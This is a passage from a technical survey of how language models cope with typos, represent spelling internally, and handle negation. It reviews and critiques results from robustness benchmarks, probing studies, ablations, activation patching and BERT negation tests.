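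#### Rewriting the problem first

Some models write out a clean version of the problem before solving it. Zhuo and colleagues gave non-thinking Qwen3-30B problems with one insertion per character and grouped its answers by whether it had first written out a clean version.

| What the model wrote | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate clean version | 22.4% | 93% |
| A clean version with errors | 44.9% | 28% |
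| No clean version | 32.7% | 33% |

Rewriting helped only if the rewrite was accurate. These figures alone don't prove that rewriting causes the improvement, because problems that are easy to rewrite may also be easy to solve.

Changing the prompt gives stronger evidence. Telling the model to remove the meaningless characters before solving the problem raised its score from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%. (Zhuo and colleagues call the 78.8% a thinking-mode result in one place, but their tables list it under non-thinking mode.) In thinking mode, the instruction raised the score from 57.5% to 72.8%. Llama 3.1-70B, which rarely rewrote problems unprompted, went from 10.0% to 50.8% with a worked example, so its low initial score was partly due to not using an ability it had.

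With two or three insertions, prompting was not enough to make the smaller models reliable. Even with a worked example in the prompt, non-thinking Qwen3-30B solved only 20.8% of the problems with two insertions and 8.5% with three.

### Ordinary typos in recent models

Real users make far fewer errors than this. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made one character edit in 10% of the words, either replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two letters. They tested models on GSM8K, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about everyday physical tasks (PIQA) and choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag). The table shows average accuracy across the four.

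| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

On these figures, GPT-5.4 is no more robust than the older GPT-4o, and its reasoning mode makes it less robust. Zhuo and colleagues mostly found the opposite for thinking modes. However, Zhu and colleagues tested the OpenAI models on a subset of 100 examples, compared with 1,000 per task for the open models, so the gap between the two GPT-5.4 modes could be partly due to chance.

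The maths results overstate the effect of typos, because some of the "typos" change the right answer. For example, swapping the digits in "12 pens" gives "21 pens", and a model that correctly solves the new problem is marked wrong. Among problems that the four open models had solved before the edits, 77% of answers were marked wrong after swaps that affected a number, compared with 33% after other swaps. The 33% figure is still high, and it is the better estimate of the effect of typos.

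The effect of a typo in an ordinary word also depends on where the word appears. Zhu and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to maths problems. Swapping letters in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while the same amount of swapping in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which was within the margin of error. Adding extra words such as "um" had almost no effect. Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on GSM8K without extra words, 84.0% with them, and 56.9% with swapped letters.

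The table makes the size of the losses look more certain than it is. In the main test, neighbouring-key errors lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 69.8% to 51.8%, a loss of 18 points. In a control experiment on 500 problems with the same nominal rate of typos, the score fell from 69.4% to 64.2%, a loss of about 5 points. Swapped letters lowered the score by 28 points in the main test and 1 point in the control. The choice of problems alone is very unlikely to explain differences this large, so some detail of the prompts or edits probably had a large effect.

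Other tests have found much smaller effects. In the French tests by Yu and colleagues, the heavier level of keyboard typos lowered the scores of six models by between 0.89 and 4.02 points. The effects may be smaller partly because they filtered out edits that changed the meaning.

Tran gives another example of flips that cancel out in average accuracy. Replacing words with commonly confused ones, such as "their" with "there", left each model's accuracy almost unchanged but altered about fifty answers per model. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports performance losses of up to about 21% on widely used benchmarks, but Tran cites a maximum of 12% from the same work, so the 21% figure needs care. Both numbers cover many kinds of meaning-preserving edits, not just typos.

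### Model size and compression

Larger models in the same family usually lose less accuracy when the input is edited. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) asked four Llama 3 models trivia questions with 4 or 16 edits per question. They averaged the results over nine types of character edits and six types of word edits, including adding slang and translating words into another language.

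| Parameters | Clean accuracy | 4 edits | 16 edits | Relative drop with 4 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 33.8% | 19.2% | 7.8% | 43% |
| 3 billion | 54.9% | 38.4% | 18.9% | 30% |
| 8 billion | 69.1% | 51.9% | 28.3% | 25% |
| 70 billion | 72.8% | 70.6% | 50.3% | 3% |

The largest model was only slightly more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter model on clean questions, but much more accurate on edited ones. Sixteen edits is a severe test for such short texts. "What is the capital of France?", for example, has only 30 characters, including spaces.

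*LANTERN* (2026) found that larger models were not always more robust to typos. Typos steadily lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the mid-sized model Phi-4 had the largest drop, 9.79%, while a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters improved slightly. The Llama model's accuracy may already have been too low to fall much.

Many people run quantized versions of these models, in which each parameter is rounded so that it can be stored with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks Qwen3-8B from about 15.3 to 3.8 gigabytes. Ayadi and colleagues found that 4-bit versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed close to the original in accuracy on edited questions. At 2 bits, models generally did much worse.

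For a fixed amount of memory, 4 bits per parameter was usually the best choice, with or without edits. A 16-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up as much memory as a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and the extra parameters helped more than rounding hurt.

Ayadi and colleagues go further and claim that quantization makes models more robust. They rely largely on a measure of uncertainty, the chance that a model was less certain about a randomly chosen wrong answer than about a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some 4-bit models scored higher than the originals, which would help developers flag doubtful answers. But a higher score doesn't mean more right answers. For the uncompressed 70-billion-parameter model, 16 edits raised the score from 0.50 to 0.60 while accuracy fell from 72.8% to 50.3%. The results support using 4-bit models on text with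 typos, but not the claim that compression makes answers more resistant to typos.

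## What models know about spelling and how they repair typos

A model with a subword tokenizer receives numbered vocabulary entries instead of letters, and the numbers don't show how a word is spelled. Yet models often answer correctly despite typos, and many can spell, so they must have learned something about letters from the order of tokens alone.

### Testing vectors for letters

Researchers look for spelling knowledge with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's internal vectors without changing the model. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained one probe for each letter. For "a", they took equal numbers of tokens with and without an "a", trained the probe on the embeddings of about 80% of them, and tested it on the rest. They put forms of the same word in the same set, so that the probe couldn't get "dives" right just because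 it had trained on "dive".

The probe can score well even if the embeddings contain no spelling information, because it also learns from its training examples. The usual control is to train the same probe on random vectors. Any success with random vectors comes from the probe and the test data, so only the difference between the two scores is evidence about the model.

In one test, Kaushal and Mahowald trained a probe to predict whether one token, such as "ome", occurs inside another, such as "some". The probe scored 86.6 with embeddings from GPT-J, an open decoder, but it still scored 70.0 with random vectors. Strings such as "en" occur inside many words, and a probe can learn which strings are common without any information about spelling. In the single-letter test, the probe scored close to 50 with random vectors, which is no better than guessing.

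Real embeddings reflect a token's length, and longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. Comparing them with random vectors doesn't rule out length as a shortcut, so Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, repeated the single-letter test with tokens of matched lengths.

| Embeddings from | Accuracy, lengths not matched | Accuracy, lengths matched |
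|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-2 | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| BERT | 69.1% | 67.1% |

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) reported a score of 93.7 for GPT-J as an average over all 26 letters. Based on a graph in that paper, Sato and Sasano argue that this figure applies only to the letter "z" and that the true average is close to their own. Even the lower figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing.

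Some of this knowledge comes from grammar. About 85% of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with 12% of all words, so an embedding that marks a word as an adverb also carries information about its letters. Sato and Sasano looked for the other sources by training small decoders on altered text and probing their embeddings.

| Training text | Subword tokens | Whole-word tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
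| Each token always replaced by the same random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter replaced at random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

In the second row, the sentences keep their grammar and meaning, but these are no longer linked to spelling. Without that link, the whole-word model learned nothing about letters, so its 61.2% on ordinary text must have depended on it.

More surprisingly, the subword model in the third row learned something about letters from random text, because of how the tokenizer merges them. In the toy vocabulary used earlier, "e" and "d" always merge, so the token "d" never directly follows the token "e" inside a word. A model can detect these missing pairs, which depend on the letters in the tokens. With a simplified tokenizer, Sato and Sasano got 62.4% accuracy on random text. When they swapped tokens at random to destroy these patterns, accuracy fell to 50.1%.

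### Do embeddings contain whole spellings?

Spelling a token is harder than recognising that it contains a "t". In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a probe on 32,000 tokens to spell each one letter by letter from its embedding, then tested it on 1,000 others. The probe spelled 31.8% of the test tokens perfectly from RoBERTa-Large's embeddings, and none from random vectors. When they removed words similar to the test words from the probe's training data, it still spelled 17.7% perfectly.

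*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion under the heading "Embeddings do not Know Characters". The paper first prompted four decoders to spell tokens by writing their letters separated by spaces. Llama3-8B spelled 94.4% of the tokens entirely correctly, and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.9%. Probes on the embeddings did much worse than the models, especially after the first letter.

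| | Itzhak and Levy | Hiraoka and Inui |
|---|---|---|
| Models | RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the Arabic model AraBERT, with 125 to about 350 million parameters | Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Amber, with about 7 billion |
| Tokens | Random entries from the vocabulary | Lowercase tokens of at least five letters that begin a word |
| Probe | Writes the whole token, using the letters it has already written | Separate classifier for each of the first five letters |
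| Counted as correct | Every letter is right | The one letter is right |
| Result from embeddings | 27–41% of tokens, or 16–20% without similar words in training | Over 80% for the first letter in three models, and less for each later letter |

The two papers' results conflict much less than their conclusions do. If a probe got each letter of a six-letter token right 83% of the time, independently of the other letters, it would spell 0.83^6, or about 33%, of such tokens perfectly. Spelling 17% of them perfectly would take about 75% accuracy per letter. This rough calculation is in neither paper, and it leaves out the help that Itzhak and Levy's probe got from earlier letters, but it shows that "a third of the vocabulary" and "not fully encoded" can describe embeddings with similar amounts of information.

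Researchers disagree about where a model gets the letters when it spells. Hiraoka and Inui trained further probes on every layer to predict the next letter from the vector at the position just before it. When the model has written "t o" as the start of "token", for example, the probe tries to predict "k" from the vector at "o". Accuracy was moderate in the early layers of most models, dipped, and then rose sharply at what they call a breakthrough layer, about 45% of the way through Llama3-8B. In three of the four models, this was also the layer that attended most to the original token. They conclude that later layers reconstruct the spelling.

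However, the model uses the vector at "o" to predict the next letter, so that vector must contain "k" in the last layers if the model is about to write "k". The breakthrough shows when the letter reaches that position, but it doesn't show that the letter was missing from the vector for "token", because attention heads may have copied it from there.

#### Stored letters and requested letters

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, separated these possibilities in 16 decoders with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They probed each word in two prompts:

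- *The word "cat" appears in this sentence.* A decoder's vectors for "cat" reflect only the word and the text before it, so a probe on them measures what the model stores without being asked for letters.
- *The last letter of the word "cat" is.* A probe on the final position measures what is available once the model has processed the question.

They compared every score with a floor, the best score a predictor could get from simple facts about the word, such as its length or which letters it contains, regardless of order. In the neutral sentence, probes for the last letter beat this floor by 31 percentage points on average. About 73% of that advantage was already in the embeddings. For the first letter, the share was 53–56%, and the middle layers added the rest.

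Asking the question added a second signal in the later layers, which was stronger in larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter scored 26 points above the floor at the answer position and 31 at the word itself. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it scored 43 points above the floor at the answer position and 34 at the word. A linear probe could hardly detect the number of letters in a word at the word itself, but it scored 38 points above the floor at the answer position when the prompt included three worked examples.

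Itzhak and Levy are right that embeddings contain a lot of information about spelling, but later layers also matter when a model has to use that information, as Hiraoka and Inui argue. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the signal in later layers is new computation, information gathered from several tokens, or stored information that has become easier for a probe to read.

Hiraoka and Inui found that a linear probe could not extract letters from embeddings, which conflicts with the results of Acharya and colleagues, who used only linear probes. Word length may explain the difference, since Hiraoka and Inui excluded tokens shorter than five letters, while Acharya and colleagues included words of three and four. Short tokens are easier to probe. In Sato and Sasano's small decoder, accuracy was 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for those of seven or more.

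Giving a model more spelling knowledge doesn't necessarily improve it. Itzhak and Levy trained embeddings until their probe could spell 93.5% of unseen tokens from them, then started training RoBERTa-Large with these embeddings. After 1,000 steps, the model's loss was within 0.01 of the loss of a model that started with random embeddings. However, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports consistent gains from a newer design.

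### From pieces to a whole word

Knowing how "doctor" is spelled helps with the typo "doctro" only if the model can connect the pieces "do", "ct" and "ro" to the word. Some models first write out a clean copy of the noisy text, but much of the repair happens inside the layers, before the model writes anything. The early layers combine the pieces of a word into a single representation of the word, a process called detokenization.

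Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, traced this process mainly in Llama2-7B, a decoder with 32 layers. They took words that normally have their own token, such as "cats", and either split the correct word into arbitrary pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", or swapped, deleted or inserted a letter so that the tokenizer split the word.

Kaplan and colleagues then used the logit lens, which finds the vocabulary entry closest to a vector from the middle of the model. It usually shows which word a model is about to predict, but they compared the vectors with the input embeddings to see which word the model had recognised. If the vector at "ts" was closest to the embedding of "cats", they counted the word as recovered.

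| Input | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word in arbitrary pieces | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Word with a typo | about 40% | 66% |

Recovery peaked around layer 15 in both cases and then declined, probably because the later layers turn to predicting the next word.

The gap between the rows suggests that wrong letters do harm beyond splitting the word into more pieces, a question that the retokenization tests on programming tasks left open. The gap isn't conclusive evidence, because Kaplan and colleagues did not match the number of pieces in the two conditions. A failure to recover the word is also weaker evidence than a success, because the vector at "ro" could carry the meaning of "doctor" even if it is closer to another word's embedding.

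A decoder can't use later tokens, so it can represent a whole word only at the word's last token. If the context that identifies a misspelled word comes later in the sentence, the model can use that context only at a later position.

#### Words without a token of their own

Many correctly spelled words also consist of several tokens, so the vocabulary has no single entry for the logit lens to find. Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes instead. They copied the vector at the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, and checked whether it wrote the original. The model did so for 64% of the words with vectors from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer.

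They conclude that the model has an inner lexicon larger than its tokenizer's vocabulary, and a further test supports this. They made nonsense words by shuffling pieces of real words, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end, and trained a classifier to distinguish them from real words using the model's vector at the last piece. The classifier was right 89% of the time at layer 13. Its accuracy reached only 61% with the second-to-last piece, so it was probably detecting complete words rather than pieces that often occur together.

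#### Attention gathers, feed-forward layers retrieve

Recovery seems to have two stages. Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in 5,571 two-token words. In the first two or three layers, the second token attended strongly to the first, much more than a single-token word attends to the word before it, but this attention then fell by up to 90%. The early layers apparently combine the pieces at the last position, after which attending to the earlier pieces is mostly unnecessary.

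The feed-forward layers then appear to supply the word. Each layer adds a vector to the existing one, and Kaplan and colleagues applied the logit lens to these additions. In the typo test, at least one addition matched the intended word in 70% of cases, usually a few layers before the full vector did.

To test whether these additions are necessary, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the additions that matched the whole word, about 5% of the total. Recovery dropped from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random additions had almost no effect. The test is partly circular because they used the logit lens both to choose which additions to delete and to measure the effect.

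Their next experiment avoids that problem by scoring the model's answers. They asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split into two tokens, and it answered 88% correctly. Accuracy fell to 74% when they deleted random additions, and to 41% when they deleted those that matched the country's name. This is good evidence that feed-forward layers help rebuild a word from its pieces. But the names were all spelled correctly, so it is less certain that the same additions repair typos.

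### Typo neurons and typo heads

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for smaller components that respond to typos. They asked ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into one important word.

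They also made a third version of each definition, with the word spelled correctly but split into as many pieces as the misspelled one. For example, if "youneg" was split into "you" and "neg", "young" might be split into "y" and "oung". The retokenization tests did not match the number of pieces word by word in this way.

A neuron here is one of the numbers in the widened middle of a feed-forward layer. Tsuji and colleagues scored each neuron by its average activation s on the three versions:

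Δ = s(typo) − max(s(clean), s(split))

Suppose a neuron averages 0.9 on typos, 0.2 on clean text and 0.7 on split words. It seems to respond strongly to typos, but its score is only 0.2 because most of that response is to words being split. Tsuji and colleagues called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons".

All ten models had many typo neurons in the middle layers. The Gemma models also had many in the first fifth of their layers, and the Llama and Qwen models in the last fifth. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the early and late layers use nearby pieces to repair a typo, while the middle layers use the wider context. They infer this from earlier research into what each group of layers does and did not test it directly.

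They tested whether the neurons matter by setting their output to zero. Each cell below gives accuracy on clean definitions, then on definitions with one typo.

| Model | Nothing removed | Random neurons removed | Typo neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% / 86% | 98% / 87% | 84% / 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% / 95% | 98% / 94% | 96% / 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% / 94% | 99% / 93% | 83% / 80% |
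| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% / 92% | 99% / 91% | 84% / 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% / 96% | 99% / 96% | 93% / 85% |

Removing typo neurons did more harm than removing random ones, so they do something useful. If they only repaired typos, removing them would not affect accuracy on clean text. But in seven of the ten models, it lowered accuracy on clean definitions by at least as many points as on misspelled ones. The other three, all Qwen models, lost more on misspelled definitions. Tsuji and colleagues accept that these neurons probably also process grammar and word structure in general, so the name "typo neurons" is misleading.

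Tsuji and colleagues measured how far each attention head was from attending evenly to all tokens, and compared the three versions in the same way. The heads that changed most spread their attention more widely when there was a typo. The researchers took this as a sign that these heads use the broader context to repair the word. They then removed the 1.5% of heads that had changed most. The table shows accuracy on definitions with one typo.

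| Model | Nothing removed | Random heads removed | Typo heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 80% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 76% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 33% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92% | 88% | 41% |

In the two larger Gemma models, randomly chosen heads mattered more than typo heads. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment once, and a random choice that happens to include a vital head can ruin a model, so these comparisons can't reliably show whether typo heads matter more or less than random ones.

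They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a component that repairs typos from one that typos disrupt. For example, one typo head in Gemma 2 9B normally tracks sentence boundaries, and the typo only disrupted it.

### Why an attention pattern doesn't prove a cause

An older finding seems to support the idea that models rely more on context when a word looks wrong. Ruscio, Maiorca and Silvestri (2023), in *Attention-Likelihood Relationship in Transformers*, replaced one token in each of about 20,000 sentences with an unlikely one and gave the sentences to five encoders. In the last layer of RoBERTa-base, the average attention from the replaced position to itself fell from 0.124 to 0.043, and the difference went fairly evenly to the rest of the sentence. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that this may be a strategy for handling words that don't fit.

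Attention weights always add up to 1, however, so when one weight drops, others must rise. Suppose a token's attention scores are 2 for itself and 1 and 0 for its two neighbours. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an edit lowers only the token's score for itself, from 2 to 0, the weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The neighbours now get 79% of the attention instead of 33%, although their scores haven't changed. Extra attention to the neighbours may therefore reflect only a weaker match between the token and itself, rather than a search for context.

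In BERT, attention from the replaced token to itself fell in the first two layers and the last three, but rose in the seven between them. Ruscio and colleagues averaged over all the heads in each layer, which could hide differences between heads.

Even a real shift in attention may not affect the answer. A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes almost nothing, and what the head adds may have no effect on later layers. Likewise, a head that attends strongly to "not" may not affect the prediction. To show that a component causes a change in the output, researchers have to alter the component and check whether the output changes.

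### How edits spread through GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured outputs, internal vectors and attention heads, and also ran an intervention of this kind. They applied six types of edit to 300 Wikipedia passages and tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2 at an edit rate of 5%.

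| Edit | Change in generated text | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | 0.54 | 6.10 |
| Neighbouring keys | 0.51 | 5.91 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 4.81 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 4.67 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 4.21 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 4.37 |

The middle column is the edit distance between the model's outputs for the clean and edited passages, divided by the length of the longer output. Character edits look by far the worst, but they affect many more words at the same rate, as in the earlier comparison with word dropout.

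Surprisal can also be a misleading measure of how much noise changes a model's output. When Chan and colleagues raised the rate of random characters from 30% to 50%, surprisal fell from 7.21 to 6.73, although the generated text changed even more. Heavier noise probably breaks the text into more short tokens, each of which is easier to predict.

They compared internal vectors using centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when the vectors of the clean and edited texts have the same pattern of similarities and falls as the patterns diverge. Character edits and typos gave the lowest values. But if a typo splits "doctor" into three tokens instead of one, every later word moves two places and the measure compares the vectors of different words, so similarity would fall even if the model repaired every typo perfectly.

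Swapping one token for another doesn't have this problem. In GPT-2, tokens chosen by a version of HotFlip lowered the similarity more than random tokens did in the same positions. With 30% of the tokens selected for replacement, the HotFlip tokens raised surprisal to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for the random tokens. The choice of replacement therefore affects both what happens inside the model and its output.

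Chan and colleagues then examined GPT-2's 144 attention heads. Some are induction heads, which respond to a repeated token by attending to the token that followed it the first time. The more a head behaved like this, the more its attention tended to spread out after an edit, with a correlation of 0.31 for typos and 0.57 for random tokens. These correlations still describe only attention patterns.

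#### Activation patching

To test for causes, Chan and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on the clean text and save the output of one attention head.
2. Run it on the edited text and record how much worse it does.
3. Run it on the edited text again, but replace that head's output with the saved one.
4. Calculate how much of the damage this undoes.

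If O is the measure of performance, such as surprisal, then

recovery = [O(patched) − O(edited)] / [O(clean) − O(edited)] × 100%

With 30% of tokens replaced at random, GPT-2's surprisal rose from 3.92 to 8.57. If patching one head lowered it to 8.10 (an invented figure), the recovery would be (8.10 − 8.57) / (3.92 − 8.57), or about 10%. Since nothing else differs between the corrupted and patched runs, the change to the head's output must have caused the improvement. But the damage may have started in earlier layers and reached the head through its input.

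Copying heads, which promote the token they attend to, tended to recover the most surprisal. The correlation between a head's copying score and its recovery of surprisal was 0.76 for replaced tokens and 0.64 for shuffled ones. After Chan and colleagues accounted for the head's layer and the overall strength of its output, the correlations were 0.73 and about 0.5. Each patch is a causal test, but the link between copying and recovery is a correlation, and Chan and colleagues don't claim that copying produces the recovery.

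They patched only these two kinds of edit, because patching requires every token in one run to have a counterpart in the other. Typos usually change the number of tokens, so the experiment doesn't directly show how a model repairs them. Tsuji and colleagues' split words could solve this problem, because "Y" and "oung" line up with "you" and "neg". A researcher could copy vectors from the correct word to the misspelled one and see which layers and heads restore the right answer.

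## How often models keep their answer when "not" is added

"Not" is a common word with its own token, so adding it, unlike a typo, doesn't change how existing words are split into tokens. Models still often answer as if it weren't there.

### Robins and trees

The best-known early result comes from *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019), which reused sentences from a 1983 study of human readers. The sentences pair each of 18 nouns with a right and a wrong category, with and without negation. For example, "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___" can each end in "bird" or "tree". These 72 sentences and 16 more from a later study make up the NEG-88 set.

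For the plain sentences, Ettinger measured completion accuracy, which is how often the expected word is among the model's top guesses. BERT's top five guesses always included the right category. BERT-large ranked it first only 44% of the time, but its errors were all harmless repetitions such as "A daisy is a daisy".

Thousands of words truthfully complete "A robin is not a ___", so completion accuracy isn't a useful measure for it. Ettinger instead checked whether the model gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one. The table shows how often it did.

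| Sentences | BERT-base, plain | BERT-base, negated | BERT-large, plain | BERT-large, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories ("A robin is …") | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Natural statements | 62.5% | 87.5% | 75% | 100% |
| Less natural statements | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

BERT-large's top two guesses for "A robin is not a ___" were "robin" and "bird", so any effect of adding "not" was small. It could still have shifted the probabilities by too little to put "tree" ahead of "bird", and the zeros in the first row would not show that.

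People's first reaction is similar. The 1983 study measured a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and reflects how well the word fits. By this measure, "bird" was also the better fit after "A robin is not a". People evidently correct themselves when they have time to think.

The lower rows come from the 16 extra items. The natural ones include "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", and the less natural ones include statements that vitamins aren't very bad. BERT did well on the natural negations and failed on all the others. Ettinger suspects this is because BERT's training data contained more statements like the natural ones, not because of naturalness itself. With so few items, the figures are only weak evidence. BERT-large also predicted "nice", "good" and "romantic" after both "is very" and "isn't very" in sentences about a fast food dinner on a first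 date.

### Birds that cannot fly

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They took facts with one word blanked out, such as "Lexus is owned by ___", from a collection called LAMA and negated them to get 42,867 sentences. They compared each model's predictions for the original and negated versions in two ways.

*Top-guess overlap* is the share of pairs for which the model's first guess is the same word. *Rank correlation* compares the whole vocabulary. Put all n words in order of probability for each version, and let d be the difference between a word's two ranks. Then

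ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

This is 1 if the order is identical and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Facts | BERT-large, overlap | BERT-large, ρ | ELMo 5.5B, overlap | ELMo 5.5B, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata (many-to-one relations) | 45.0% | 0.85 | 89.4% | 0.96 |
| Common sense (ConceptNet) | 31.3% | 0.89 | 53.5% | 0.96 |
| Reworded questions (SQuAD) | 41.9% | 0.87 | 53.1% | 0.96 |
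| Dates of birth | 0.3% | 0.57 | 7.5% | 0.91 |

BERT-large completed "Birds can ___" with "fly" at a probability of about 61%, and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly" at about 74%. But its answer changed from "Toyota" to "Ferrari" when "not" was added to a sentence about which company owns Lexus.

A model can handle negation correctly and still have a high rank correlation, although Kassner and Schütze took high values on both measures as a sign that models don't understand negation. Suppose a model handles "Birds cannot ___" perfectly by moving "fly" from first place to last and leaving the other words in order. "Fly" moves n − 1 places and each of the other n − 1 words moves up one, so Σd² = (n − 1)² + (n − 1) = n(n − 1), and ρ = 1 − 6/(n + 1). With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, that is 0.9997, higher than any value in the table.

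A reviewer had similar doubts, so Kassner and Schütze also compared pairs of plain sentences with different answers, such as the birthplaces of Einstein and Newton. For most kinds of fact, the rankings of predicted words correlated less between these pairs than between plain and negated sentences, so adding "not" changed the ranking less than changing the name did. But a model that correctly ranked a few words lower after "not" would show the same pattern.

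Overlap is easier to interpret, but it includes facts that the model originally got wrong, and repeating a wrong answer after "not" gives a true sentence. Low overlap doesn't prove that a model understands negation. Overlap was almost zero for dates of birth because people rarely write that someone was "not born in" a year, and the models' guesses were often nonsense.

The same is true of NEG-88. *Life after BERT* (2022) ran Ettinger's items on more models and found that several scored above zero on the negated ones. One version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, got 27.8%. However, it completed both "An ant is a" and "An ant is not a" with "vegetable", so its negated answer was correct only because it repeated its wrong answer to the first sentence. RoBERTa-large was the exception, changing its predictions in 33% of cases.

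Kassner and Schütze's experiment gives little support to their own suspicion, a common one, that these failures occur because negated sentences are rarer than plain ones in training text. They trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". It learned about 90% of the sentences it had seen but got only about 20% of new ones right. It did just as badly on new plain sentences as on new negated ones, so the experiment mostly shows that this small training set didn't teach it to generalize.

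### Tests that supply the context

A more basic objection is that "fly" may be a good guess after "Birds cannot". Encoders learn to predict the words people write, and people don't write "Birds cannot" only to state facts about birds in general. Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, point out that someone might say "Birds cannot fly" while looking at ostriches, or quote it to deny it. "Birds cannot breastfeed" is true, but hardly anyone has a reason to say it. On this view, BERT misjudges the situation in which the sentence would be used, but may handle "not" correctly.

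Their solution was to put the relevant fact in the text itself:

*Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ___.*

The blank still has many good answers, but "draw" is clearly wrong. Gubelmann and Handschuh made the test harder by choosing a verb that the model already tended to predict for that name and profession. They then compared how often the model repeated the verb after the negated sentence and after a plain one, such as a sentence about a printer who "tries to draw as often as possible". Several models repeated it less often after the negation, and Gubelmann and Handschuh concluded that earlier work had been too pessimistic.

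In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) repeated part of the experiment without connecting words such as "however", which signal the contrast. The table shows how often two models repeated the verb after a plain sentence and after a negated one.

| Second sentence | RoBERTa-large | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| She likes to ___ | 44.2% → 27.3% | 24.6% → 3.3% |
| She does like to ___ | 31.8% → 25.1% | 91.8% → 58.3% |
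| She really likes to ___ | 94.1% → 25.3% | 99.6% → 73.6% |
| She really does like to ___ | 99.8% → 55.9% | 100% → 96.3% |

Negation lowered the repetition rate in every row, but the words "does" and "really" often had a larger effect. Adding "really" to the plain version raised RoBERTa-large's repetition rate by 50 points, while negation lowered it by only 17 points in the first row. The plain and negated sentences also used different verbs, with "tries to" in one and "doesn't like to" in the other.

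The low rates of verb repetition without negation are another problem. RoBERTa-large failed to repeat the verb in 68% of the plain sentences with "does", so when it also fails to repeat the verb after a negation, we can't tell whether the negation had any effect.

Kletz and colleagues therefore built a stricter test from minimal pairs. For each model, they kept only the combinations of name, profession and verb for which the model repeated the verb in the plain version. The repetition rate starts at 100%, so any drop must come from the edit.

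| First sentence | Second sentence | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. | She is happy to ___. | Repeats "smoke" (by selection) |
| Jessica is a dancer who doesn't like to smoke. | She is happy to ___. | Avoids "smoke" |
| Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. | She isn't happy to ___. | Avoids "smoke" |
| Jessica is a dancer who doesn't like to smoke. | She isn't happy to ___. | Usually repeats "smoke" |
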